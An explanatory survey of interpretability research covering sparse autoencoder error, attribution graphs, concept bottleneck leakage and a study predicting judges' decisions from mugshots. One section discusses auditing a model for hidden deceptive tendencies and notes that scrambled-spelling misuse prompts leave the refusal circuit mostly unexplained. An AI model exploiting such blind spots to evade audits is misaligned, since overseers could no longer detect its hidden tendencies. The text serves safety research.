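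KL = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. Across the layers, the reconstruction raised the divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but this did not explain the difference, because shrinking the original activation to the same length without changing its direction had almost no effect.

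One possible explanation is that random errors are unusually harmless. If the later layers use only half of an activation's dimensions, a random error, which spreads evenly over all of them, has half of its squared length in dimensions that don't affect the output. An SAE's error lies mostly in the dimensions where real activations vary, which are probably also the ones the model uses. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the error, so the SAE's error would increase it twice as much as a random error of equal length. A factor of 4.5 would require the model to use about 22% of the dimensions.

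Later tests support this kind of explanation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) reports that two follow-up studies used the difference between two real activations as the control direction. With this control, the SAE's error no longer did unusual damage. The error is therefore about as harmful as a push of the same length towards the activation for some other text. It does affect directions that matter to the model, but it is not uniquely destructive, contrary to what Gurnee's original comparison had suggested.

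### Missing features and mistaken ones

Removing the error e can raise the loss for two reasons. The SAE may have no feature for some variable, so the reconstruction leaves out information that the later layers use. The SAE can also add false information. For example, a feature for French text might be wrongly active with a strength of 2 on an English sentence. The error then contains −2 times that feature's direction, which cancels the mistake when e is added to the reconstruction. Removing e leaves the false signal in place, so the loss rises even if the dictionary has a feature for every variable. This harm from a replacement value is called spoofing, and the added loss does not distinguish it from missing information.

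Engels and colleagues tried to separate the two. They fitted the linear map B that best predicts the error from the activation, and split the error accordingly:

e = Bh + r

They call Bh the linear error and r the nonlinear error. (The formula omits a constant offset.) A missing feature should contribute to the linear error. Suppose the activation is h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the SAE has learned only d₁. The error is f₂d₂, which a linear map can compute exactly because f₂ equals d₂ · h. If the SAE has instead learned both directions but wrongly sets f₁ to zero whenever it is below 0.5, the error is f₁d₁ on those inputs and zero on the rest. No linear map can reproduce this threshold.

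Engels and colleagues fitted these maps on about 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on 97,000 others. The maps explained 15–72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate linear formula explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction. It would have been close to 1 if the maps were only correcting for the SAEs' tendency to make activations too short.

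Shi and colleagues point out that the 15–72% is not quite the share of the total error that is predictable, because it is an average over the entries of the error, and some entries vary much more than others. Even if an error is predictable, it may not be made of features that people could understand.

### What larger SAEs recover

If the linear error consists largely of missing features, it should shrink as the SAE gets larger. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of the activations' variance that SAEs with W features leave unexplained:

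unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122, whatever the width. Subtracting it from the curve gives the linear part:

| Features in the SAE | Total unexplained | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 19% | 6% | 12% |

A 64-fold increase in the number of features cut the linear error roughly in half and left the nonlinear error unchanged. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little as the SAEs grew. It fell more reliably when the SAE could use more features at once.

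Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and descriptions of its features were about 5 percentage points less accurate. These differences are small, but they fit the view that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn.

The nonlinear error still matters for predictions. To measure each part's effect on the loss, Engels and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction h − e, with one part of the error, p, added back:

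share of the damage undone = (L(h − e) − L(h − e + p)) / (L(h − e) − L(h))

Adding back either part undid damage roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have undone slightly more for its size. But this does not show that the nonlinear part carries information missing from the features, because adding it back also cancels the SAE's mistakes.

The projected 19% limit depends on the method as well as the model. Engels and colleagues kept the directions from one set of SAEs but chose the active features and their strengths with a slower, more careful search. The projected limit fell from 18.6% to 13.6%, while the nonlinear part barely changed. Both limits are projections for an SAE of unlimited size, so they assume that the trend continues.

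Gao and colleagues also found that SAE errors seem to level off above zero, and suggested that activations contain a component without sparse structure. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison between GPT-2's activations and random data that has no such structure. By the fitted exponents, making an SAE ten times as wide reduces the width-dependent part of the error by about 45% for the activations but only 9% for the random data. If activations did contain an unstructured component like this, larger SAEs would hardly reduce the error from it. There could also be other explanations. For example, some variables, such as a running count of characters, follow curves, which an SAE can only approximate with many straight directions.

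Larger SAEs also tend to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a small SAE reconstructs a text badly, a larger one probably won't solve the problem.

### Variance and importance

These percentages measure how much of the activation the SAE misses, not how much the missing part matters. Shi and colleagues cite an example in which the direction with the highest variance at one site in a model had no effect on the output after the first token. One SAE used 593 features for this direction. Another, trained to preserve the model's output as well as its activations, used only two.

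Conversely, a small share of the variance in activations can have a large effect on a model's output. In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues summarise, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the component of the activations to which a model's later words were most sensitive. For a typical concept, this component contained only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the activations did so in only 5%. The experiment covered one kind of task in proprietary models and did not test how much of the sensitive component an SAE captures. Still, it shows that a 5% reconstruction error could contain most of what matters for some behaviour, or almost none of it.

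### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

Researchers can find out how much a behaviour depends on e by treating the error as one more component of the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-70M, a small language model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A circuit is a set of components, called nodes, that together produce a behaviour. Their circuits contained feature nodes and error nodes, and each error node held the entire reconstruction error at one place in the model. These errors made up 1–15% of the activations' variance.

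One task was to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". Marks and colleagues kept the nodes of a circuit C, replaced every other node with its average value, and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the full model.

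Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the small circuits relied on error nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, performance collapsed. Removing the errors of individual attention and multilayer-perceptron blocks did less damage, probably because each block adds to the total only once. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using the same SAEs but a different method of choosing the nodes.

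The features were also necessary. Removing just a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. The features and the errors therefore behave like the two inputs of an AND gate. Removing either could eliminate nearly all of the behaviour, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 70% of it to the features and 30% to the errors.

### What the error nodes may carry

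*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* (2025) reports preliminary experiments on the same grammar task in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb, because faithfulness scores become unstable when the full model has no clear preference. When they replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept those averages in place but restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original strengths, which raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85.

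This suggests that the errors in earlier layers hold intermediate steps in computing later features. Information that no feature captures at layer 12 could then appear in an ordinary feature at layer 18, where a researcher could find it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the errors may also affect the answer by other routes, and restoring the features may bypass the damage.

Swapping in the errors from a sentence with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, so at least some of the errors must contain information about the particular sentence. A reader of the study had suggested that the errors contain no information about the verb and only keep the activation within its usual range. Without them, the later layers might receive an activation so unlike normal ones that they fail to compute the features. The errors may have this effect too, but it would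 not explain the result of the swap. Repeating the experiment with the linear and nonlinear errors separately would help to show which part contains the information about the sentence.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used error nodes in much larger diagrams, called attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features, the errors and the possible outputs. The links show how strongly each node directly affects later ones. Error nodes have links to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so the graph doesn't show what causes the errors. With all the errors included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly by construction, so the match doesn't mean that the features explain the output.

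Two scores show how much of a graph depends on the errors. The completeness score is the share of the input to nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens, giving more weight to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total strength of all paths to the output that runs from the prompt without starting at an error. Ameisen and colleagues compared ordinary transcoders with "cross-layer" ones, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The table gives averages for 10 million features in the 18-layer model:

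| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |

The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step of a path. For cross-layer transcoders, if 80% of the input at each step comes from explained sources, the explained fraction of a 2.3-step path's strength is 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60. The same calculation for per-layer transcoders gives 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Both results are close to the measured scores, so most of the improvement from cross-layer transcoders seems to come from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step.

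Errors account for 39% of the influence in the cross-layer graphs, as measured by the replacement score. The calculation ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so two large errors that cancel out would still count in full. The figure therefore does not measure how much of the model's behaviour comes from errors.

The 39% also doesn't include the unexplained computation that determines which earlier tokens each attention head reads from, which the graphs take as given. For example, a model completing "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" can find an earlier "Aunt" and repeat the name that followed it, "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not how the model found it. Ameisen and colleagues report that such omissions make some graphs essentially useless.

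The researchers found informative mechanisms on many prompts despite the error nodes. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked for malicious software in words with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but they could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They note that transcoders probably do badly on text so unlike their training data. Someone trying to misuse a model may well write such text, so the features can be least complete on the prompts where safety researchers need them most.

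### Searching for a dangerous property

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model has no tendency to deceive its users. The auditor looks through all of an SAE's features and finds none related to deception. This is some evidence that the tendency is absent, and how much depends on the search. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the property, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it were there. If the search never gives false alarms, the probability after finding nothing is

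P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With p = 20% and s = 60%, this is 0.08/0.88, or about 9%. With s = 95%, it is about 1.2%. It reaches zero only if s = 1, meaning a search could never miss the property.

The auditor can find the property only if the SAE has captured it and the auditor recognises the feature. If the SAE has an 80% chance of capturing the property, and the auditor then has a 75% chance of recognising the feature, the chance of finding the property is s = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. Better descriptions can raise the 75% but not the 80%, because a property that exists only in e has no feature to describe.

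Loss recovered doesn't measure how likely the SAE is to have captured a particular property. Suppose a dangerous behaviour depends on a variable that matters for only one token in a million. If the SAE misses that variable and the loss on those tokens rises by 10 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. The score in the earlier example would fall by about 0.0001 percentage points, too little to notice. Overall accuracy similarly failed to reveal the loss of a single class in image classifiers.

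An SAE can also reconstruct most of the activity while lacking most of the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs with only 4,096 features on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some much more common than others. Chanin assumed that each SAE learned roughly the 4,096 most common features and treated the other 12,288 as missing. If the k-th most common feature is active in proportion to 1/k, the missing three quarters account for only about 13% of all feature activity. Real models may also have many rare features. According to Shi and colleagues, when Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers still expected to be orders of magnitude short of a complete list.

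A larger dictionary would not fully solve the problem. In a theoretical analysis, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that standard SAEs generally weaken or lose some true features unless those features are extremely sparse (very few are active at once). A feature may also be in the dictionary but fail to respond. Shi and colleagues describe one in Gemma-2-2B that is active on words beginning with S but inactive on "short", because a more specific feature for that word carries the information about its first letter. Someone who monitored only the general feature would conclude that the model had not represented the S.

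### What an audit can still find

These limits apply when an audit tries to prove that a dangerous feature is absent. An audit that finds a dangerous feature and confirms its effect has succeeded, however much of the activation remains unexplained. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that they described as responding to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Holding some features at high or low strengths changed the model's output in the expected way. These examples were selected, so they show that a search can find such features but not how often it would succeed.

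Marks and colleagues tested a search in a case where they could check the result. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which all the professors were of one gender and all the nurses of the other. They then tested it on texts with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its answers matched profession in 61.9% of cases and gender in 87.4%, so it had mostly learned gender. A researcher inspected the features it used and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Its answers then matched profession in 88.5% of cases and gender in 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relationship.

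The audit succeeded even though the SAEs had left some of the activations unexplained. Removing the features that the researcher selected eliminated most of the classifier's reliance on gender. The researcher needed the balanced test texts to confirm this, because the list of features could not show whether the unexplained part still carried a strong gender signal to the classifier.

To detect a property they can name in advance, researchers can use a probe instead of an SAE. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and it can read the whole activation, including e. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison across 500 concepts in which several supervised methods detected the concepts better than SAE features did. But a probe needs suitable examples and covers only the property it was trained to detect. If it fails, the activation may still contain the information in a form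 that a simple classifier cannot read. An SAE can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for, so the two methods complement each other.

Auditors could also estimate s directly. They would train models to have known hidden properties, give the models to researchers who don't know what to look for, and count how often the search succeeds. The estimate would apply to real dangers only to the extent that they resemble the planted properties. A property deliberately trained in with many examples may be easier for an SAE to capture than one that emerged on its own and rarely affects the output.

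It might also be possible to remove e instead of searching it. If a model always ran on the reconstruction at one layer, the later layers could receive only what the features carry. An auditor would still have to understand the features and how they combine, but nothing could pass through that layer in the error. The model would lose quality by the amount measured at the start of this section, which for GPT-4 in 2024 was equivalent to cutting its training compute by nine tenths.

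## Predictive content left over after a list of named concepts

An SAE learns its own features, and researchers then try to describe them. Researchers can also start from a list of named concepts and measure how much a network's predictions improve when it can use information beyond the list. This improvement is the list's residual predictive content. In a study of judges' decisions, people described part of such a residual as two facial traits, which lawyers working with defendants had not recognised as important.

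### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes a score for each named concept, then predicts an answer from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it might estimate whether the bill is yellow and whether the wings are striped, then use these estimates to choose a species. These models are often tested on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, usually with a list of 112 such attributes.

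Z denotes the activations of the network that processes the photograph, C the concept scores it computes from Z, and Y the correct answer. The second step receives C but not Z. As Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, this design lets a user check and correct the scores. If the model has mistaken a black bill for a yellow one, the user can change that score and the second step will compute a new answer.

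In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make it a general requirement for interpretability that fixing the concepts should fix the model's output. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change its answer. The requirement applies only to the model's answer. The same concepts may not determine the correct answer, since plums are also small and round.

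### The information a list omits

The mutual information I(Y;Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the model computes C from Z, anyone who knows Z can also work out C, so adding C provides nothing new:

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z,C)

The chain rule of information theory splits the right-hand side into the information from C and whatever Z adds for someone who already knows C:

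I(Y;Z,C) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;Z|C)

Combining the two equations gives the residual:

I(Y;Z) − I(Y;C) = I(Y;Z|C)

The residual is never negative, and it is zero only if Z adds no information about Y once C is known. No second step can recover the residual information from C.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, and report that their interpretable language models perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. But if the residual in the equation is above zero, a model that predicts from C alone lacks relevant information however it is designed, so it needs either more concepts or another channel. Their theory includes a residual part, which they try to keep separate from the interpretable part.

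The equation also assumes that the concept values come from Z. If people supply the true values instead, those values may contain information that the network did not extract from the picture. The difference I(Y;Z) − I(Y;C) can then be negative.

### Two bits that predict only together

A residual need not belong to a missing feature. Suppose the list contains a concept c but omits a variable u. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the correct answer is

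y = c XOR u

which is 1 when c and u differ and 0 when they match. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. Flipping either switch changes the light, but someone who can see only one switch cannot tell whether the light is on.

If c is 0, y equals u, which is 1 half the time. If c is 1, y is the opposite of u, which is also 1 half the time. Knowing c therefore provides no information about y, and by the same argument neither does knowing u. Knowing both determines y completely. The table compares this with two other cases, measured in bits:

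| Correct answer | From c alone | From u alone | From both | Residual after naming c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c XOR u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c, where u is a copy of c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The pair (c, u) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Crediting the whole bit in the first row to u would be a mistake. If researchers had named u and omitted c, the residual would still be one bit, and by the same reasoning all of it would belong to c. u has a share of its own only in the third row. The second row shows that a residual of zero does not prove that a network uses the named concept, because the network might be using the copy.

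As with the AND gates described earlier, ablation also cannot divide the credit between the two variables. Replacing either one with its value from another example lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A simple search for the missing variable also fails with XOR. A researcher who checks which unnamed variables correlate with y will discard u, because its correlation is zero. To find u, the researcher would have to look separately at the cases where c is 0, in which u always equals y, and the cases where c is 1, in which u is always the opposite of y.

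Even naming u might not remove the apparent residual. Many concept bottleneck models use a linear second step, which adds up weighted concept scores and so cannot compute XOR. The best linear step gets three of the four combinations right, so accuracy would stop at 75%, and a researcher might look for a third concept that does not exist.

### Leakage

Concept scores can also make the residual look too small. A concept may have only two values, but its score can be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. In the XOR example, a model could learn these scores for c:

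| True c | True u | Model's score for c | Correct answer y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the score identifies c correctly every time. But y is 1 exactly when the score is near the middle, so a flexible second step can predict y perfectly from a score that is supposed to represent only c, which researchers call leakage. The measured residual is therefore zero, even though c itself provides no information about y.

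Leakage makes corrections unsafe. If a user sees 0.6 and raises it to 1 to confirm that c is present, the second step will probably treat the case like the last row and change a right answer into a wrong one. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

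To measure leakage, Parisini and colleagues compared the information in the model's score ĉ with the information in the concept's true value c:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)) / H(Y))

H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the result lies between 0 and 1. In the table above, it is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A companion measure compares how much information the concept scores carry about one another with how much the true concept values carry about one another.

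Tests of the measure covered eight settings, including bird photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Each test replaced the model's concept scores with the true values and recorded how much less accurate the model was than one whose second step had been trained on true values from the start. The correlation between this shortfall and the new measure ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older leakage score. Some models cannot leak, because their second step receives only yes-or-no values and learns from the true ones. For these models, the new measure was close to zero, but the older score was not.

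Ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem. Two models that classified pictures of simple shapes predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they were given the true concept values, one model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 points.

The 2025 measures could miss leakage that is spread over several scores, because they cover only single concepts and pairs of concepts. Suppose one score also encodes a random bit r, and another also encodes r XOR y. Neither bit alone reveals anything about y or the other bit, so both measures are zero, even though the two bits together determine y exactly.

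Training can reduce leakage by penalising errors in the concept scores more heavily, but Parisini and colleagues found that this did not eliminate it. Researchers measuring the residual should therefore pass only yes-or-no values to the second step.

### Models with a separate channel for the residual

Designers can give unnamed information a separate channel instead of letting it leak into the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier versions of this approach. Some add unnamed variables next to the concepts, and others add the output of an unrestricted predictor to the concept-based prediction. Another searches for directions that carry the missing information and tries to match them to additional named concepts.

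Marcou and colleagues tested their own design by shortening complete lists of concepts. For 50 kinds of animal they kept 9 of 85 concepts, and for the CUB birds they kept 22 of 112. The table shows how often each model chose the right class:

| Model | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yes-or-no concepts alone | 68.4% | 49.0% |
| The same with a residual channel | 91.8% | 68.2% |
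| Concept embeddings | 91.9% | 64.8% |
| Unrestricted network | 92.5% | 64.8% |
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 76.2% | 84.9% |

The residual channel added 23 points for animals and 19 for birds. With the complete lists, it added less than one point in both cases, as expected if the channel mostly replaces missing concepts.

The last row shows that the two gains need different interpretations. For animals, the model with a residual channel scored almost 16 points higher than a classifier given all nine concepts without error, so at least that much of its accuracy must come from information outside the nine. For birds, perfect knowledge of the 22 concepts would give 84.9% accuracy, well above the model's 68.2%. Its whole gain could therefore come from recovering details of the 22 concepts that the predicted yes-or-no values had lost. But when Marcou and colleagues gave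 the bird model the true concept values, its accuracy rose above 90%, so the channel did contain information that the named concepts lack.

The third row shows how leakage can hide a residual. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a long list of numbers instead of one score. The gap between this model and the unrestricted network is only 0.6 points, so nine concepts seem nearly enough to identify the animals, but the gap is 24 points when the concepts are limited to yes or no.

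A model with a residual channel may come to rely on it and ignore the concepts. When Marcou and colleagues used 500 unnamed variables on the bird data instead of their usual 20, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model with ordinary training. They restored the effect of corrections by penalizing wrong answers that remain after every concept is set to its true value.

Their design also updates the residual when a user corrects a concept. It treats concept scores and unnamed scores as correlated variables with a joint normal distribution. For a single corrected concept c and an unnamed score r, the expected change is

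change in r = (covariance of c and r / variance of c) × change in c

If the two are uncorrelated, r does not change. The update keeps the channel consistent with the correction, but nobody has yet worked out what the unnamed variables represent. Marcou and colleagues leave that for future work.

### How an unnamed variable distorts the named ones

A missing concept can also change how important the named concepts appear. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the best accuracy that named concepts alone can achieve when all variables are normally distributed and their effects are additive.

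In the simplest case, there is one named concept c with variance 1 and one unnamed concept u, and the answer is "yes" whenever c + u is positive. Let u = ρc + v, where ρ is a fixed number and v is independent of c and also has variance 1. For ρ of −1 or more, the formula becomes

best accuracy from c alone = ½ + arctan(1 + ρ)/π

If ρ is 0, the best accuracy from c alone is 75%. It rises to 81% if ρ is 0.5 and falls to 65% if ρ is −0.5. The part of u that c cannot predict is the same in all three cases. At ρ = −1, c alone is no better than guessing because u cancels its effect on average, even though c still contributes to the answer as strongly as before.

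The general formula divides the predictive signal into three parts, which the researchers informally call "known-knowns", "known-unknowns" and "unknown-unknowns". In this example, squaring 1 + ρ gives 1 + 2ρ + ρ². The 1 is the known-knowns, the signal from the named concept. The 2ρ + ρ² is the known-unknowns, which come from the overlap between c and u. The variance of v measures the unknown-unknowns, which c cannot recover.

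"Frustration" refers to a hidden concept whose relationships with two named concepts conflict with the relationship between those two. In 28,000 news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment are inversely correlated, but both rise with emotional intensity. All three help predict sarcasm. The researchers trained one model with only the two kinds of sentiment and another with intensity as well. They then compared the named concepts with SAE features, giving more weight to directions that affect the prediction. The conflict was smaller when the model included intensity, and a similar experiment on telling gulls from terns gave the same result.

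The evidence from real data is thin. Both comparisons used ten overlapping training sets and gave a p-value of 0.0488, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also knew which concept was missing because they had removed it. Their measure may indicate that a list is incomplete, but they have not yet used it to find a concept that nobody had named.

### Predicting judges' decisions from mugshots

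Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, started with leftover predictive content that nobody had named. They studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. In their main data, judges jailed 23.3% of defendants.

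A network that received only the defendant's mugshot predicted judges' jailing decisions with an AUC of 0.625, where 0.5 is guessing. A model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and gender reached 0.780. Measured by how far each AUC exceeds 0.5, the face accounted for 45% of the predictable part of the decisions, and by another common measure, 27%. Jailing rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions and the quarter with the lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

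Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked how much of the variation in the network's predictions known variables could explain. These were gender, age, race, skin tone, four traits from earlier psychology research (attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness), and people's guesses about which of two defendants a judge had jailed. Together they explained 22.3% of the variation, and gender alone explained 19.5%.

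Some of the other 77.7% could be errors by the network rather than useful signal. A better test is whether the network still helps predict judges' decisions once the known variables are included. The known facial features explained 1.6% of the variation in decisions, the network explained 3.3%, and both together explained 3.7%. The network therefore added 2.1 points, nearly two thirds of its own 3.3. By this measure, too, most of the network's signal was unnamed, though it is a small part of what determines a judge's decision.

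### Putting the residual into words

To find out what the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan first considered a standard method that highlights the most influential pixels. When they tried it on a network that estimates age, the method highlighted almost the whole face. It also doesn't show how the highlighted areas would have to change to alter the prediction.

Instead, they trained a second network to generate realistic artificial mugshots, then changed each face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. The image had to remain a plausible mugshot at every step, because changing pixels freely would soon produce something that doesn't look like a face. Each resulting pair of images showed much the same person but had different predicted chances of jail, for example 13% and 41%.

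As a check, they made pairs of faces that differed in predicted age. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. The method could therefore convey at least one familiar concept.

In the main experiment, 54 participants looked at 50 pairs each and guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail, learning the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy was barely better than chance at first but reached 67% after 30 pairs. With real mugshots, people had been right only 51.4% of the time. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% of the 54 participants mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

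A separate group of 343 people rated 32,881 real mugshots for grooming, which tested whether the description applies outside the artificial pairs. Their ratings explained 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions. This probably understates the role of grooming, because individual raters often disagreed about the same face. Adding the ratings to all the known variables raised the explained share from 22.3% to 23.6%, leaving 76.4% unexplained.

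Ludwig and Mullainathan next trained a new predictor on pairs of jailed and released defendants who looked equally well-groomed and had similar skin tones. The predictor could no longer use grooming, so the altered faces had to differ in other ways. This time people described the faces that judges were more likely to release as rounder, wider or heavier. Judges jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the most well-groomed quarter, and the least heavy-faced quarter 7 points more often than the most heavy-faced.

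Each of the two traits explained more of the network's predictions than any known variable except gender. Even so, Ludwig and Mullainathan expect that many more factors remain, and they do not know how many rounds the method can support. Matching defendants becomes harder with each added trait.

Even with more rounds, the method can reveal only traits that the image generator can vary and that people already have words for. A variable that works like u in the XOR example would be especially hard to name. Increasing it would raise the prediction for some faces and lower it for others, so people comparing many pairs would see no consistent difference.

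### Discoveries and shortcuts

A residual may consist of concepts that researchers have yet to discover and name. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2026 position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, recommends SAEs for finding them. The paper calls a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. For instance, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

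A residual may also be a sign that the network relies on a shortcut. Suppose someone photographs every dog outdoors and every cat indoors. A list of body parts would leave a residual, because the network can also use the background. "Grass" would be an accurate name for part of it, but we would learn nothing about dogs. Peng and colleagues list finding such spurious correlations as one use of SAEs, so the same method can lead to discoveries or expose shortcuts. A researcher can't tell which of the two they have found just by finding a good name for it.

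Testing on new data can expose some shortcuts. Photographs of dogs indoors would quickly reveal this one. Ludwig and Mullainathan set aside 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted their paper, and their main findings held up on those cases. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all the cases came from the same county, so any confounding variable could have the same effect in both sets.

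Researchers can also check whether the residual remains after they account for a suspected confounder, as others did for hospitals' imaging settings when studying the prediction of race from x-rays. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that grooming and heavy faces did not appear to be mere stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also asked whether judges might be using the face as a guide to risk. If that explained how strongly jailing followed the network's predictions, each extra percentage point of predicted jailing would have to come with 1.14 points of extra rearrest risk, but the observed figure was 0.61. This is rough evidence, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, and police decisions about whom to arrest may also depend on appearance.

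Such checks cover only recorded variables. Judges read the police report and may hear from lawyers and relatives, while the network had none of this information. If dishevelled defendants tend to have more damaging police reports, grooming could predict jail even if judges ignored it.

Changing the trait itself gives stronger evidence. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked volunteers to act as judges and gave them criminal records paired with mugshots. The researchers had randomly altered the faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. The volunteers were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the changes were random, differences in the records cannot explain this result. But the volunteers were not real judges, and altering a face to look better groomed may also change other things about it.

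The purpose of the prediction also matters. An effect of a defendant's grooming on judges' decisions is a discovery for someone studying how judges decide, even if the judges are wrong to be influenced by it, but it is a shortcut that a system trained on past decisions to identify dangerous defendants should not learn.

Researchers can apply some of these tests to an unnamed residual. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 2021 study in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from x-rays better than clinicians could, but the researchers could not identify the defects responsible. Testing that network at another hospital, on patients matched for age, weight and x-ray machine, would still show whether its advantage depends on any of these.

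## How much stays undescribed when the descriptions improve

Features that nobody can describe today may become describable with better tools. This seems to have happened with neurons in language models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI found that only about 2% of the neurons they tested were interpretable. In late 2026, one of them estimated that most neurons in newer models have one main function that people can understand. How far this applies to undescribed features in general depends on whether the networks, the tools or the standard for interpretability changed in between.

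### What a neuron adds to the activation

The neurons in this debate are the units inside a language model's multilayer-perceptron blocks. In many recent models, a neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the block, and g and u are lists of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that the first factor controls whether the neuron is active and the second determines the activation's sign. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of w.

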